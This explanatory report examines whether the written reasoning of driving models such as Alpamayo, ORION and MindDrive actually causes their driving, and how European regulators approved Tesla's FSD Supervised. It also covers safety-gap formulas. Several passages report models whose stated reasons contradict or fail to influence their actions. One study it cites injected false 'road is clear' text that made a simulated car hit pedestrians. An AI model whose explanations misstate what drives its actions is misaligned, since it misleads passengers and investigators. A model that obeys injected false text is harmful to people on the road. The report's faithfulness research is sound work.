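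The labeller starts from a moment about half a second before the recorded driver changed speed or direction, and lists the relevant things visible in the previous two seconds, so the reason cannot cite a pedestrian who had not yet appeared. The labeller then watches the next six seconds, picks what the driver did from a list of 15 decisions, and joins cause and decision in a sentence. In the cut-in scene, the decision would be "yield". According to *Alpamayo-R1*, reasons written this way scored 132.8% higher for cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 graded them and agreed with human graders 92% of the time.

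But nobody asked the recorded drivers why they braked. The training sentences are explanations written afterwards, so the network learns to write what a sensible observer would say about a manoeuvre. Outsiders can't check how often those explanations are wrong, because NVIDIA released the first model's parameters but not its training data or recipe, as KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) points out.

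After this training, the engineers used reinforcement learning to reward good reasoning, good paths and agreement between the two. A simple program scores agreement as 1 if the sentence and the path match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA reports that this stage improved consistency by 37%. A score of 1 doesn't show that the path follows from the words, because the images may have already determined the path and the words may merely predict it.

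### What the written reasons gained

NVIDIA compared three versions of a small model on difficult scenes, measuring the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of six predicted paths. The error was 0.994 m for a version that produced only paths, 0.928 m for one that first listed basic actions such as "gentle decelerate", and 0.868 m for one that wrote full reasons. Full reasons reduced the error by 13%, but listing actions without reasons achieved about half of that reduction.

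In the AlpaSim simulator, the model left the road 35% less often than the path-only version and had 25% fewer close encounters. But the test had only 75 scenes, so the 25% reduction may amount to a few events.

A model can also do well in AlpaSim without a large language model. KE:SAI trained a network with 68 million parameters in under a day on one machine with eight graphics processors, and it outscored Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, which has about 10 billion parameters. If good driving scores don't require written reasons, the case for written reasons depends much more on whether they give people true information about the driving.

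NVIDIA now lets carmakers adapt a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, and deploy it commercially, as the Chinese technology news site TMTPost (2026) reported in August. In November, NVIDIA introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model small enough to run in a car. It takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from camera image to path, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). A car at 25 m/s travels less than 5 m in that time, so the model is fast enough for the cut-in. The model saves computation by writing reasons only when it needs them, so if it wrongly treats a dangerous moment as routine, an investigator may find no written reason at all.

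### Changing the words to see whether the driving changes

Researchers often grade what a model says and how it drives separately. In *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making*, Gan, Dao and Zettsu (2025) had language models recommend and justify evasive manoeuvres for seven named kinds of risk, including a merging vehicle. The best model scored 0.94 for agreement with human drivers. That is a good result for the recommendations, but it doesn't show the justifications produced them.

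A better test is to change the words while keeping everything else the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, fed it back and recorded how far the path moved. In one edit, they changed "nudge left" because of a truck on the right to "nudge right" because of a truck on the left. In another, they deleted the text.

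Any change of wording can disturb a network slightly, so the researchers also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. These are the average shifts in metres:

| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.639 | 3.28 |
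| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | −0.018 | 2.41 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, changing the decision in the text had no more effect than a paraphrase, so its sentences can't usefully be called the reason for its driving.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of a decision, but rewriting the decision moved its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. The rewrite shifted the end of the path by 2.1 m on average. Fully following a changed decision would often shift it much further. For example, a car that keeps going at 10 m/s travels 60 m in six seconds, while one that brakes from that speed at 4 m/s² stops after 12.5 m.

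On average, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning moved its path hardly any further than paraphrasing it did (0.005 m). This suggests that the images supply most of what the action expert needs, so accurate reasoning adds little, although a false sentence can still shift the path.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path matched the direction given in its text. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side, left or right, in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, which is no better than chance. Part of this difference may come from the test, which determines direction from where the path ends, so a small move to the left on a road that curves right could count as a contradiction. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about 7 m apart, which suggests that many were full turns and therefore easier to classify. Even AutoVLA's high agreement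 can be misleading, because the meaning of its words had little influence on its path.

In a further test, the researchers took the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from the images. The new reasoning never mentioned the missing object, so the reasoning depends on the camera images. But the new path did not always match the new reasoning.

Song and colleagues, as summarised by Manalu and colleagues, had reached a similar conclusion by training models with and without written reasoning. Models trained without it still planned well, and Song and colleagues called the reasoning a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator".

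### Small effects that add up

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *VLADriveBench*. They replaced the reasoning of three models in the driving simulator CARLA and concluded that Alpamayo 1.5's words strongly affect its driving. When they inserted a sentence about a non-existent car on an empty road, the model's planned distance for the next two seconds fell by only 0.39 m. But they inserted the sentence again at every step, and after 5.9 seconds the car had travelled 20 m less than it would have without the sentence.

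The two studies are compatible because a car makes a new plan several times a second, so a false sentence that persists can have a large effect even if it changes each plan only slightly. The simulator also looked unlike the real roads on which NVIDIA had trained the model, which probably weakened the influence of the images. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of their effects as an upper limit.

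They agree with the other study about ORION. Its driving matched its words better than Alpamayo's did, but shuffling the words of a sentence that made it slow down had almost no effect on its driving. Repeating the word "depicts" slowed it nearly twice as much as the original sentence. A passenger could not tell this from ORION's fluent explanations.

The researchers then tested whether words could override what the cameras showed. They placed an obstacle in the simulated road and repeatedly gave Alpamayo 1.5 false text saying that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Without the false text, the model always stopped.

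Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off. A model's words can explain its driving only if they influence it, but then a false sentence can cause a crash. The fuzzy rules for the cut-in have the same weakness, since a wrong gap value produces a wrong risk value. But those rules receive only a gap and two speeds, whereas a language model can describe an obstacle that isn't there. In scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned things that weren't there 17% to 19% of the time, though the unfamiliar simulator may have raised that rate.

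*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) treats the influence of the words as something engineers can adjust. At each step in generating the path, the action expert calculates one adjustment with the reasoning and another without it:

adjustment used = adjustment without reasoning + w × (difference that the reasoning makes)

At w = 1 the model behaves as before, at 0 its words have no effect, and at 2 their effect is doubled. The method doesn't detect false reasoning, so someone still has to decide when to trust the words. If the car stored the difference between the two calculations, an investigator could also see after a crash how much the words had affected that decision.

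### A stated decision that the planner has to follow

Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, try to keep a driving model's stated decisions consistent with its driving. They started from MindDrive, a model whose stated decision contradicted its planned path in 83.5% of video frames. In one simulated turn, MindDrive repeatedly output a decision to hold a slow or moderate speed while its planned speeds rose, and the car hit a pedestrian.

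Commit2Drive can output only four decisions: stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate. Each comes with a number, such as a target speed. A lookup table converts the decision and number into a code, which the planner uses to set its speed. The planner also receives information about the scene, so it could learn to ignore the code. To prevent this, the researchers trained the planner on several versions of the same scene. They used the recorded path and recalculated the timing for each of the other decisions that would be safe and legal. The scene alone then no longer determined the right answer, so the planner had to use the decision.

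On a subset of ten test routes, the stated decision contradicted the plan in only 1.8% of frames. When the researchers forced a different decision, the plan followed it at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. Without the extra versions of each scene, contradictions rose from 2% to 25%. The forced-decision result is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than fluent text, because the planned speed changed when the researchers changed the stated reason for it.

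Each stated decision explains only one moment, though, because Commit2Drive makes a new plan at every step. The car's eventual behavior still differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames. An investigator would therefore need the whole series of decisions, not just the one nearest the crash. The decision also covers only speed, and the language model that chooses it remains a black box. The investigator could tell from the log that the car slowed because the system had decided "slow down", but would be less certain why it had decided that.

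People can inspect some of the rules around the network. Before each decision, a program lists facts from the network's perception, including the distance to the car ahead, its closing speed, the time to collision (TTC) and the time headway. But Commit2Drive's stated target speeds only go up to 15 m/s, so in the cut-in scene it couldn't output the obvious decision to slow to 20 m/s.

A reader can also see that the training data define a safe decision too generously, because the program checks for collisions over the next three seconds only. Suppose a car at 10 m/s is 20 m behind another at 5 m/s, which again gives a TTC of 4 seconds. If the car behind accelerated gently, about 2 m of the gap would remain after three seconds, so "accelerate" would count as safe, although the recorded driver would rarely have done that.

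Since the planner needs only a decision and a number, a rule can supply them instead of the language model. Zhang and colleagues added one rule for red lights and another that orders a stop when the time to collision is too short. The planner carried out these orders without retraining, and a rule took 5.4 milliseconds to decide, compared with 35.5 for the language model. On the ten routes, the driving score fell slightly, from 53.09 to 51.57 out of 100, and the test provided no evidence that the rules made the car safer.

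Making a model's words match its plan doesn't necessarily make it the best driver. Commit2Drive scored 78.5 on the full benchmark, slightly above MindDrive's published 78.0. SimLingo, a model of similar size trained on its own data, scored 85.1, although its words contradicted its plans in 49.3% of frames.

Engineers can also check for contradictions between a model's words and its plan while the car is driving, as Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) propose in *Drive the Thoughts*. It is less clear how the car should respond to a contradiction. When MindDrive's words and plan conflicted on recorded drives, the words were wrong in 71% of cases and the plan in 13%, so a car that braked at every contradiction would mostly be braking because the words were wrong.

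### What explanations do to trust

Passengers can't run these tests, so they decide whether to rely on the car from the explanations they read or hear. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, asked 232 people to judge simulated drives in which the car explained itself, sometimes incorrectly. Errors in the explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car. They also lowered ratings of how well it drove, even though the driving was identical.

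People therefore used the explanations as evidence about the driving. That is reasonable if the same reasoning produces both, but it would be a mistake for a model like ORION. The experiment concerned errors that people could notice. A plausible explanation unrelated to the car's action would probably not lower trust, and might raise it.

People don't always prefer more explanation. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo and colleagues tested 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Some heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard neither. People preferred to hear only the reason. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. These drivers shared control with the car, so the results may not apply to passengers in a robotaxi.

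### A minimum gap that anyone can calculate

A rule-based check doesn't depend on the network's explanation of its decisions. The best-known set of rules for such checks is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye published in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It covers following another vehicle, cutting in, right of way and blocked views. The rule for following is the simplest to derive.

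The gap is safe if the car behind can still stop in time in the worst case. In that case, the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at a rate it can guarantee. The cut-in scene uses illustrative values: a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s², and maximum braking of 8 m/s² by the car ahead.

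- During the response time, the car behind travels 25 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 12.75 m and reaches 26 m/s.
- It then needs 26² ÷ (2 × 4) = 84.5 m to stop.
- The car ahead stops within 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 m.
- The minimum gap is 12.75 + 84.5 − 25 = 72.25 m.

In general, where v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car ahead:

minimum gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here t is the response time, a is the acceleration, b is the guaranteed braking of the car behind, and B is the hardest braking of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough if the car behind brakes no harder than the car ahead, because the gap can't close and open again before both have stopped.

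The actual gap of 20 m breaks the rule, which requires 72 m. The required distance is close to the 70 m at which the fuzzy driver model in UN Regulation 157 rates the same situation as fully safe, since both calculations compare stopping distances. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also has a rule against cutting in too closely, so the driver who cut in would be at fault, not the car behind.

### Who chooses the numbers

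The 2017 paper fixes the formula but leaves its values open. IEEE standard 2846, from 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model should make about other road users but does not prescribe numbers. Unless an authority sets the values, the manufacturer has to choose them.

The choice makes a big difference. This table changes only the guaranteed braking of the car behind. The last column gives the most cars that could pass in one lane each hour if all were 4.5 m long, travelled at 25 m/s and kept exactly the minimum gap:

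| Guaranteed braking | Minimum gap in the cut-in scene | Minimum gap, both cars at 25 m/s | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 72 m | 58 m | 1,440 |
| 6 m/s² | 44 m | 30 m | 2,610 |
| 8 m/s² | 30 m | 16 m | 4,400 |

Most cars can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, but not on a wet or icy one, so a manufacturer that assumed 8 m/s² everywhere would lose the safety guarantee in bad weather. Assuming 4 m/s² is safer, but it requires longer gaps, which other drivers will keep moving into.

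Recovering from a cut-in involves the same conflict. Suppose the other car continues at 72 km/h and the check makes the car brake at 4 m/s² until the gap satisfies the rule again. After a response time of 0.5 seconds at constant speed, the car would have to brake for about 2.4 seconds, slowing from 90 to 56 km/h. Slowing so suddenly could endanger the car behind. If the car ahead keeps its speed, braking at just over 0.7 m/s² after the same response time is enough to avoid contact. A designer could permit a gentler recovery, but the car would then spend longer at a gap from which it might not be able to stop in time.

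People can settle these disagreements openly. An engineer who thinks the car ahead might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 can calculate that the minimum gap rises to 77 m, and a regulator can ask how the larger gap would affect traffic.

### A rule-based system beside the learned one

When a check rejects a plan, another planner can take over if one is ready. In January 2026 NVIDIA presented this kind of arrangement for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. One set of programs drives end to end with a learned network, while a second, which NVIDIA calls a classical safety stack, runs in parallel and uses conventional software. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, described a third program that chooses between them. It lets the network drive when its confidence that the network can handle the situation is high enough, and otherwise switches to the simpler system. The human driver still has to supervise.

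The launch announcements didn't include figures for how often the classical system takes over, how many of the network's mistakes it catches, or how often it intervenes needlessly. The CLA's five-star Euro NCAP rating covers crash protection and emergency assistance, not the choice between the two systems. Public evidence for the general approach is better in simulation. In the tests by Le Large and colleagues, a rule-based safety check more than halved the Mosaic planner's collisions.

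The program that chooses between the systems also needs scrutiny. People can read why it switched systems if it uses a fixed rule about gaps and speeds, but if it relies on a learned estimate of confidence, the most important decision may come from a black box.

### What the check can't explain

Suppose the network in the cut-in scene plans to continue at 25 m/s and the following-distance rule overrides it. The log can show that the car braked because the gap was 20 m and the minimum was 72 m, but not why the network planned to continue. The network may have ignored the other car, predicted that it would speed up, or learned from human drivers that short gaps are normal. Engineers need to know which, because the same fault could cause a mistake that the rule doesn't cover.

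The check also gives no reason for the plans it accepts, which in normal traffic should be nearly all of them. If the network brakes hard when the road ahead is empty, the plan passes the following-distance rule because the car keeps a safe distance from everything ahead, but a passenger or the driver behind would still want an explanation.

The rule also cannot detect errors in perception. Small errors in speed have a fairly small effect: if the estimate of the other car's speed is off by 1.04 km/h, the error in the roadside-camera study, the minimum gap changes by only about 0.7 m. But if perception misses the car or places it 80 m ahead instead of 20 m, the plan still passes. A check that uses the network's perception would have the same errors, but one with its own sensors and detection software could catch some of them, as Volvo's separate braking system might have done in Tempe.

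## How regulators approve systems they cannot read

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own driving systems and the regulator checks them afterwards. In Europe, an authority has to approve a new system before the public can use it, so European authorities had to decide what evidence to accept for an end-to-end network, which has no written driving rules to inspect. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, was the first in Europe to approve Tesla's network for ordinary drivers, on 10 April 2026.

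FSD Supervised is a driver assistance system. It can take over most driving tasks, but the driver remains responsible and must always be ready to take control. RDW stresses that a car with the system is not self-driving. Tesla has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving, as ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) notes. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, is an independent road-safety organisation and one of the approval's main critics.

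### An exemption for new technology

UN Regulation 171 contains the ordinary requirements for systems that help a driver steer and control speed. Existing rules let drivers take their hands off the wheel only on motorways, and only if the system meets certain conditions. FSD Supervised also lets them do so in towns and on country roads, and it can start manoeuvres by itself.

The Finnish transport authority, Traficom (2026), mentions another obstacle: parts of existing law don't fit an end-to-end network, because the law was written for separate functions that an authority can examine one at a time. A single network may have no separate lane-keeping program to examine.

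RDW therefore used Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, which lets a country approve new technology that conflicts with existing requirements. The manufacturer has to show that the technology provides at least the level of safety set by those requirements. Ford had already used the same article for a hands-off motorway system.

News reports differ on the legal basis. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) cites UN Regulation 171, while *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (heise, 2026) cites Article 39. Both could be right if RDW applied the UN regulation to the ordinary features and the Article 39 exemption to the rest. ETSC asked RDW whether it had done so, in a list of questions attached to its letter to the European Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026).

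The Dutch approval of Tesla's network is provisional and at first applied only in the Netherlands. Other EU countries can recognise it while they wait for an EU-wide decision. If the Commission authorises the system, Article 40 requires it to start adapting the general rules. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same technology.

### Eighteen months of testing

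RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, its staff did more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. They also used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe. Most of that distance must come from Tesla's own driving, because covering it in 3,000 hours would require an average speed of 600 km/h.

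RDW compared test cars that used FSD Supervised to recent Tesla models without it. This is better than comparing them to all cars on the road, since new cars tend to be safer than old ones. RDW's data specialists also reviewed how Tesla had collected and analysed its data.

This much testing can reveal common faults but not rare ones. Even if the 1.8 million km had included no serious crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on the serious crash rate would be about one per 600,000 km. Mattas and colleagues cite an estimate that proving self-driving cars are safer than human drivers would take nearly 200 million hours of driving. That is more than 60,000 times as long as RDW's own tests.

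By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. If there were no serious crashes, the upper limit on their rate would fall to one per 8 million km, but ordinary drivers have fatal crashes much less often than that. RDW doesn't define a relevant incident or say whether the system was on for the whole distance. The crash figures also leave out any mistakes by the system that drivers corrected in time.

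The distance per car was only about 600 km. Drivers may become less attentive after months of uneventful driving, so the first 600 km provide little information about that risk.

### Disputed evidence from Tesla

Tesla told regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands that cars using its system in the United States travelled more than seven times as far between crashes as the average driver. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that researchers objected to this comparison, partly because Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag for its own cars but used a national rate that included minor crashes. RDW says it did not rely on these statistics.

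*Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal, reports that seven traffic-safety researchers who examined Tesla's European study for Reuters saw other weaknesses in it. Tesla compared cars driven by its professional test drivers with cars driven by ordinary owners, so the drivers' skill could explain some of the difference. The test cars had also covered too little distance to compare crash rates. Tesla instead counted events such as hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and infrequent use of the indicators.

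Hard braking can be a useful warning sign, but the researchers consider honking and indicator use poor measures of danger. They all concluded that the study provides no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes. RDW's comparison of cars with and without the system resembles this study, but RDW hasn't published the measures it used, so outsiders can't tell whether the same criticism applies.

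Reuters also obtained emails in which Tesla repeatedly tried to reduce the intensity of the Dutch review and had some success in influencing the test methods. Five experts in automated-vehicle regulation were concerned about RDW's impartiality after reading the exchanges. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and does not compromise its independence.

### Relying on the driver

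RDW explains why the system is safe more in terms of the driver than the network. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel. An inattentive driver gets warnings and, if the warnings don't work, temporarily loses access to the system. Drivers must also complete a tutorial and a quiz before switching it on.

In April, RDW wrote that this strict monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it wrote that the system was "at least as safe". The later claim is weaker and closer to the legal test in Article 39. Neither statement compares the network's decisions with a human driver's.

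Traficom describes monitoring and intervention by the driver as the "primary means of risk management" for Tesla's system. It views the system positively overall and says it often makes safer decisions than a person. But it notes that Tesla's manual warns of sudden, unexpected manoeuvres. A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to put them back before correcting such a manoeuvre, and the wheel may be turning at the time.

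In the cut-in scene, the driver would first have to judge whether the car would brake by itself. The gap shrinks by 5 m every second. A driver who starts braking after 3 seconds must decelerate at about 2.5 m/s² to avoid contact, and one who waits another half second must decelerate at 5 m/s². The driver therefore has reason to intervene early, but someone who intervenes at every cut-in gains little from the system.

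Traficom expects drivers to anticipate situations in which the system will make a mistake. That is difficult with an unreadable network, because nobody can derive a complete list of those situations from it. Most drivers wouldn't study the rules of a readable system, but the manufacturer could, and could then add a specific warning to the manual, for example that the system does not predict that people will cross outside a crosswalk.

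According to Popa, some owners in the United States have also defeated the driver monitoring with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves. The European software differs from the American version, so these tricks may not work in the Netherlands. ETSC has asked RDW for evidence on how accurately the sensors detect a driver holding a phone and how hands-off driving affects reaction times.

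### Monthly reports and a confidential file

RDW is temporarily requiring reports every month instead of every year. It collects and analyses data on the system's operation and safety, and can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla. Frequent reports are especially useful for an unreadable system, because a fault that nobody could find by inspection may first appear as a pattern of incidents.

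It is less clear who will do this work in other countries. ETSC (2026) reports that at a July meeting, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse the reports for every country that adopts its approval. RDW answered that if something happened in another country, it would contact the authorities there. ETSC also notes that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB, the US agency that investigated the Tempe crash. A software fault can affect every car with the same version, so ETSC wants investigators to treat such crashes more like aviation accidents and publish their findings.

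RDW has not published the detailed evidence for its approval. Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, report that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. RDW says publication would reveal commercial secrets. It also says it made its own decision to withhold the documents, according to *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

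Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, argues that the tests and their results should be public because of the public interest in them. Six other European authorities, including those of Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to release test data, so citizens of some countries that have accepted the approval can't examine the evidence for it. ETSC would like a public debate before the EU votes, because the committee that will decide meets in private.

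### No EU vote by early December

The committee, made up of member state representatives, discussed the system on 30 June but did not vote. Before its October meeting, *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reported that 25 minutes had been set aside for further discussion, again with no vote planned. The Commission then moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December. On 1 December, ETSC still said only that a vote might take place at that meeting.

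Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that nearly a dozen countries had followed the Dutch approval by late November, and that Italy was the most populous to begin a rollout. Germany's transport minister also supports rapid approval across the EU (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*).

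*Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Sweden's transport authority has urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removes its ability to exceed speed limits. In the version that Traficom assessed in June, the driver could allow speeds up to 50% above the detected limit. If the detected limit was 80 km/h, the car could travel at up to 120 km/h. If it braked at 8 m/s², it would need 69 m to stop from that speed, compared with 31 m from 80 km/h.

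Tesla says it offers the setting because the system sometimes misreads the limit and might otherwise drive too slowly for the traffic. Traficom accepts that the setting gives drivers useful flexibility but notes that it also lets them speed deliberately. It asked whether the Dutch assessment had covered unusually high speeds, since a deep-learning system may perform poorly in situations that its training did not include.

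The speed setting is one of the few parts of the system that people can read. Sweden could object to a specific number and propose a change without access to the network. An objection to how the network judges a cut-in would require many tests, and Tesla might not be able to resolve it by changing one setting. RDW has since approved changes to the system and its new name, so the version before the committee in December may differ from the one that Traficom described.

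### Rules for cars without a supervising driver

Authorities can't rely on an attentive driver if the car drives without one. EU Regulation 2022/1426 was Europe's first framework for approving such automated driving systems. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations' vehicle forum adopted two further sets of rules with the same requirements. One is UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China but which does not provide for mutual recognition.

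Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some lighter vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises vehicle rules. Neither set of rules covers driver assistance, so neither applies to FSD Supervised.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained the approach in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after approval than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer must support it with simulations, track tests and driving on real roads, and auditors examine the company's safety management.

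The central requirement is that the system poses "no unreasonable risk". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Regulation 157 contains simulated drivers for that comparison in three motorway situations. A system that drives in cities needs a comparison for many more, including those involving pedestrians and cyclists.

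The UN's published accounts of the rules include no duty to explain individual driving decisions or to use readable logic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the global technical regulation, lists a documented safety case, validation and reporting after deployment, all of which a manufacturer could provide for an end-to-end network. According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), authorities may consider the manufacturer's description of the system and its safety concept when they choose their own tests. That description could identify the kind of network and its sensors without explaining any particular manoeuvre.

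SAE, an association of automotive engineers, proposed wording for the guidance that would require the manufacturer to analyse the root cause of any collision during testing and explain it. If the driving system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would also have to provide evidence that it has dealt with the causes before approval.

How useful that explanation is depends on the system. After the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers could name the faulty instruction. The developers of an end-to-end network might only be able to report that, after retraining, it no longer braked late. Both answers might satisfy the guidance, but the second gives an authority much less reason to believe that the engineers have fixed similar cases.

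### Stored data and the starting date

Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight. This ensures some evidence after a crash, but a record of speed, steering and braking alone would not be enough to replay it through an end-to-end network. The drafting group has listed data storage among the items it needs to amend or improve.

Industry groups told the drafting group that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash in heavy vehicles and would trigger too many recordings. They preferred to trigger a recording when the system detects a collision. But a system that fails to detect a collision might also fail to save the data needed to find out why. This is a particular concern when a truck hits a pedestrian and barely slows.

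Reports differ on when the UN rules take effect. UN News gives "roughly one month" after adoption, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) quotes the secretary of the responsible working party, who expects January 2027. January is more plausible for Regulation 185, because countries have six months to object to a new regulation under the 1958 agreement. The global technical regulation has no single starting date because each country must turn it into national law. China, for example, plans its own regulation with more detailed requirements.

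### Uncertainty that continues after approval

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) examines how EU Regulation 2022/1426 deals with systems that authorities can't fully inspect. Eriksson starts with three forms of opacity described by the sociologist Jenna Burrell. A company may keep an algorithm secret, people may lack the skills to read it, or it may be too complex for anyone to follow. Eriksson adds a fourth, the opacity of behaviour that emerges when a vehicle interacts with an open physical environment.

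This addition weakens the case for readable rules, because readable rules don't remove the fourth form. An engineer might have predicted from PDM-Closed's rules that it would get stuck waiting for a gap in dense traffic, but only by also predicting how the other drivers would behave.

Eriksson finds three changes in how Europe regulates vehicles. Authorities limit the roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated system may operate. They test how the whole system behaves in chosen scenarios instead of examining how its components work. They also rely increasingly on public-road tests and on monitoring after approval, so testing and ordinary use are no longer clearly separate.

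Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty, and that authorities and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicles are on the road, which makes the public part of the experiment. The Dutch approval concerns a different kind of system under a different regulation, but it closely fits the second and third changes, because RDW judged overall behaviour and then required monthly reports. It fits the first less well, because FSD Supervised works on most roads and in almost all weather, and relies mainly on the driver to protect against situations it can't handle.

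Some uncertainty is unavoidable with any design, because no test programme can cover enough distance to measure how often rare crashes happen. Eriksson's more serious criticism concerns the public's role. Pedestrians in Amsterdam did not choose to take part, and in its June statement RDW gave them one sentence about the results.

### How engineers build the safety argument

A safety case breaks a general claim into smaller ones that engineers can support with evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's 2024 guidance on artificial intelligence and safety, also calls for such an argument. The guidance doesn't turn a network into readable rules, so engineers have to choose evidence that suits the system. This table is an illustration for the claim that a car responds safely to cut-ins:

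| Part of the claim | Evidence for a rule-based planner | Evidence for an end-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the other vehicle | Tests of the perception software | Tests of the whole system, and of internal layers if they mark vehicles |
| It responds in time at any gap and speed | Calculation from the rules, then tests | Simulation of many gaps and speeds |
| Irrelevant details don't change the response | The planner never receives them, but perception still needs testing | Tests that vary each detail |
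| An update has caused no new fault | Comparison of the changed rules, then tests | Repetition of all the tests |

The third row makes the biggest difference to the amount of testing. If engineers simulate 27 speeds for each of two cars, 50 gaps and 10 sideways speeds, they have a manageable 364,500 combinations. If the network's response could also depend on 10 kinds of light and weather and 20 types of vehicle, the number rises to 72.9 million. There are other possible influences too, as Motzkus and Bernhard found features in driving networks that responded even to a car's colour.

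Engineers can simulate only the most informative combinations and argue that the rest are similar. In its proposed wording for the UN guidance, the European Commission suggests judging coverage by the environment, the driving skills involved, the type of scenario and the rules of the road, and acknowledges that none of these is enough alone. For an opaque network, the claim of similarity is the weakest step in the argument, because engineers know which cases look similar to a person but not which ones the network treats as similar.

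The same draft guidance would have manufacturers test with people who resemble the expected users, not only with engineers. Tesla's European study would not meet that standard, because the cars using the system had professional drivers. The guidance doesn't apply to driver assistance, but its reasoning applies even more strongly there, because safety depends on how well an ordinary person supervises the car.

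### The case for judging behaviour

People on the road need a car that avoids hitting them, whatever reasoning it uses. A behavioural test can compare how a fuzzy controller, a hand-written planner and a neural network respond when the same vehicle cuts in front of them. Requiring readable logic could exclude the safest system, and regulators would have to define "readable", which researchers have not managed to do.

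Readable logic doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Zu and colleagues published a braking formula that overstates the demand ninefold in the cut-in scene. Uber's car failed to brake even though its categories and action steps were explicit. Realistic tests of the right situations could have exposed both faults without anyone reading the logic.

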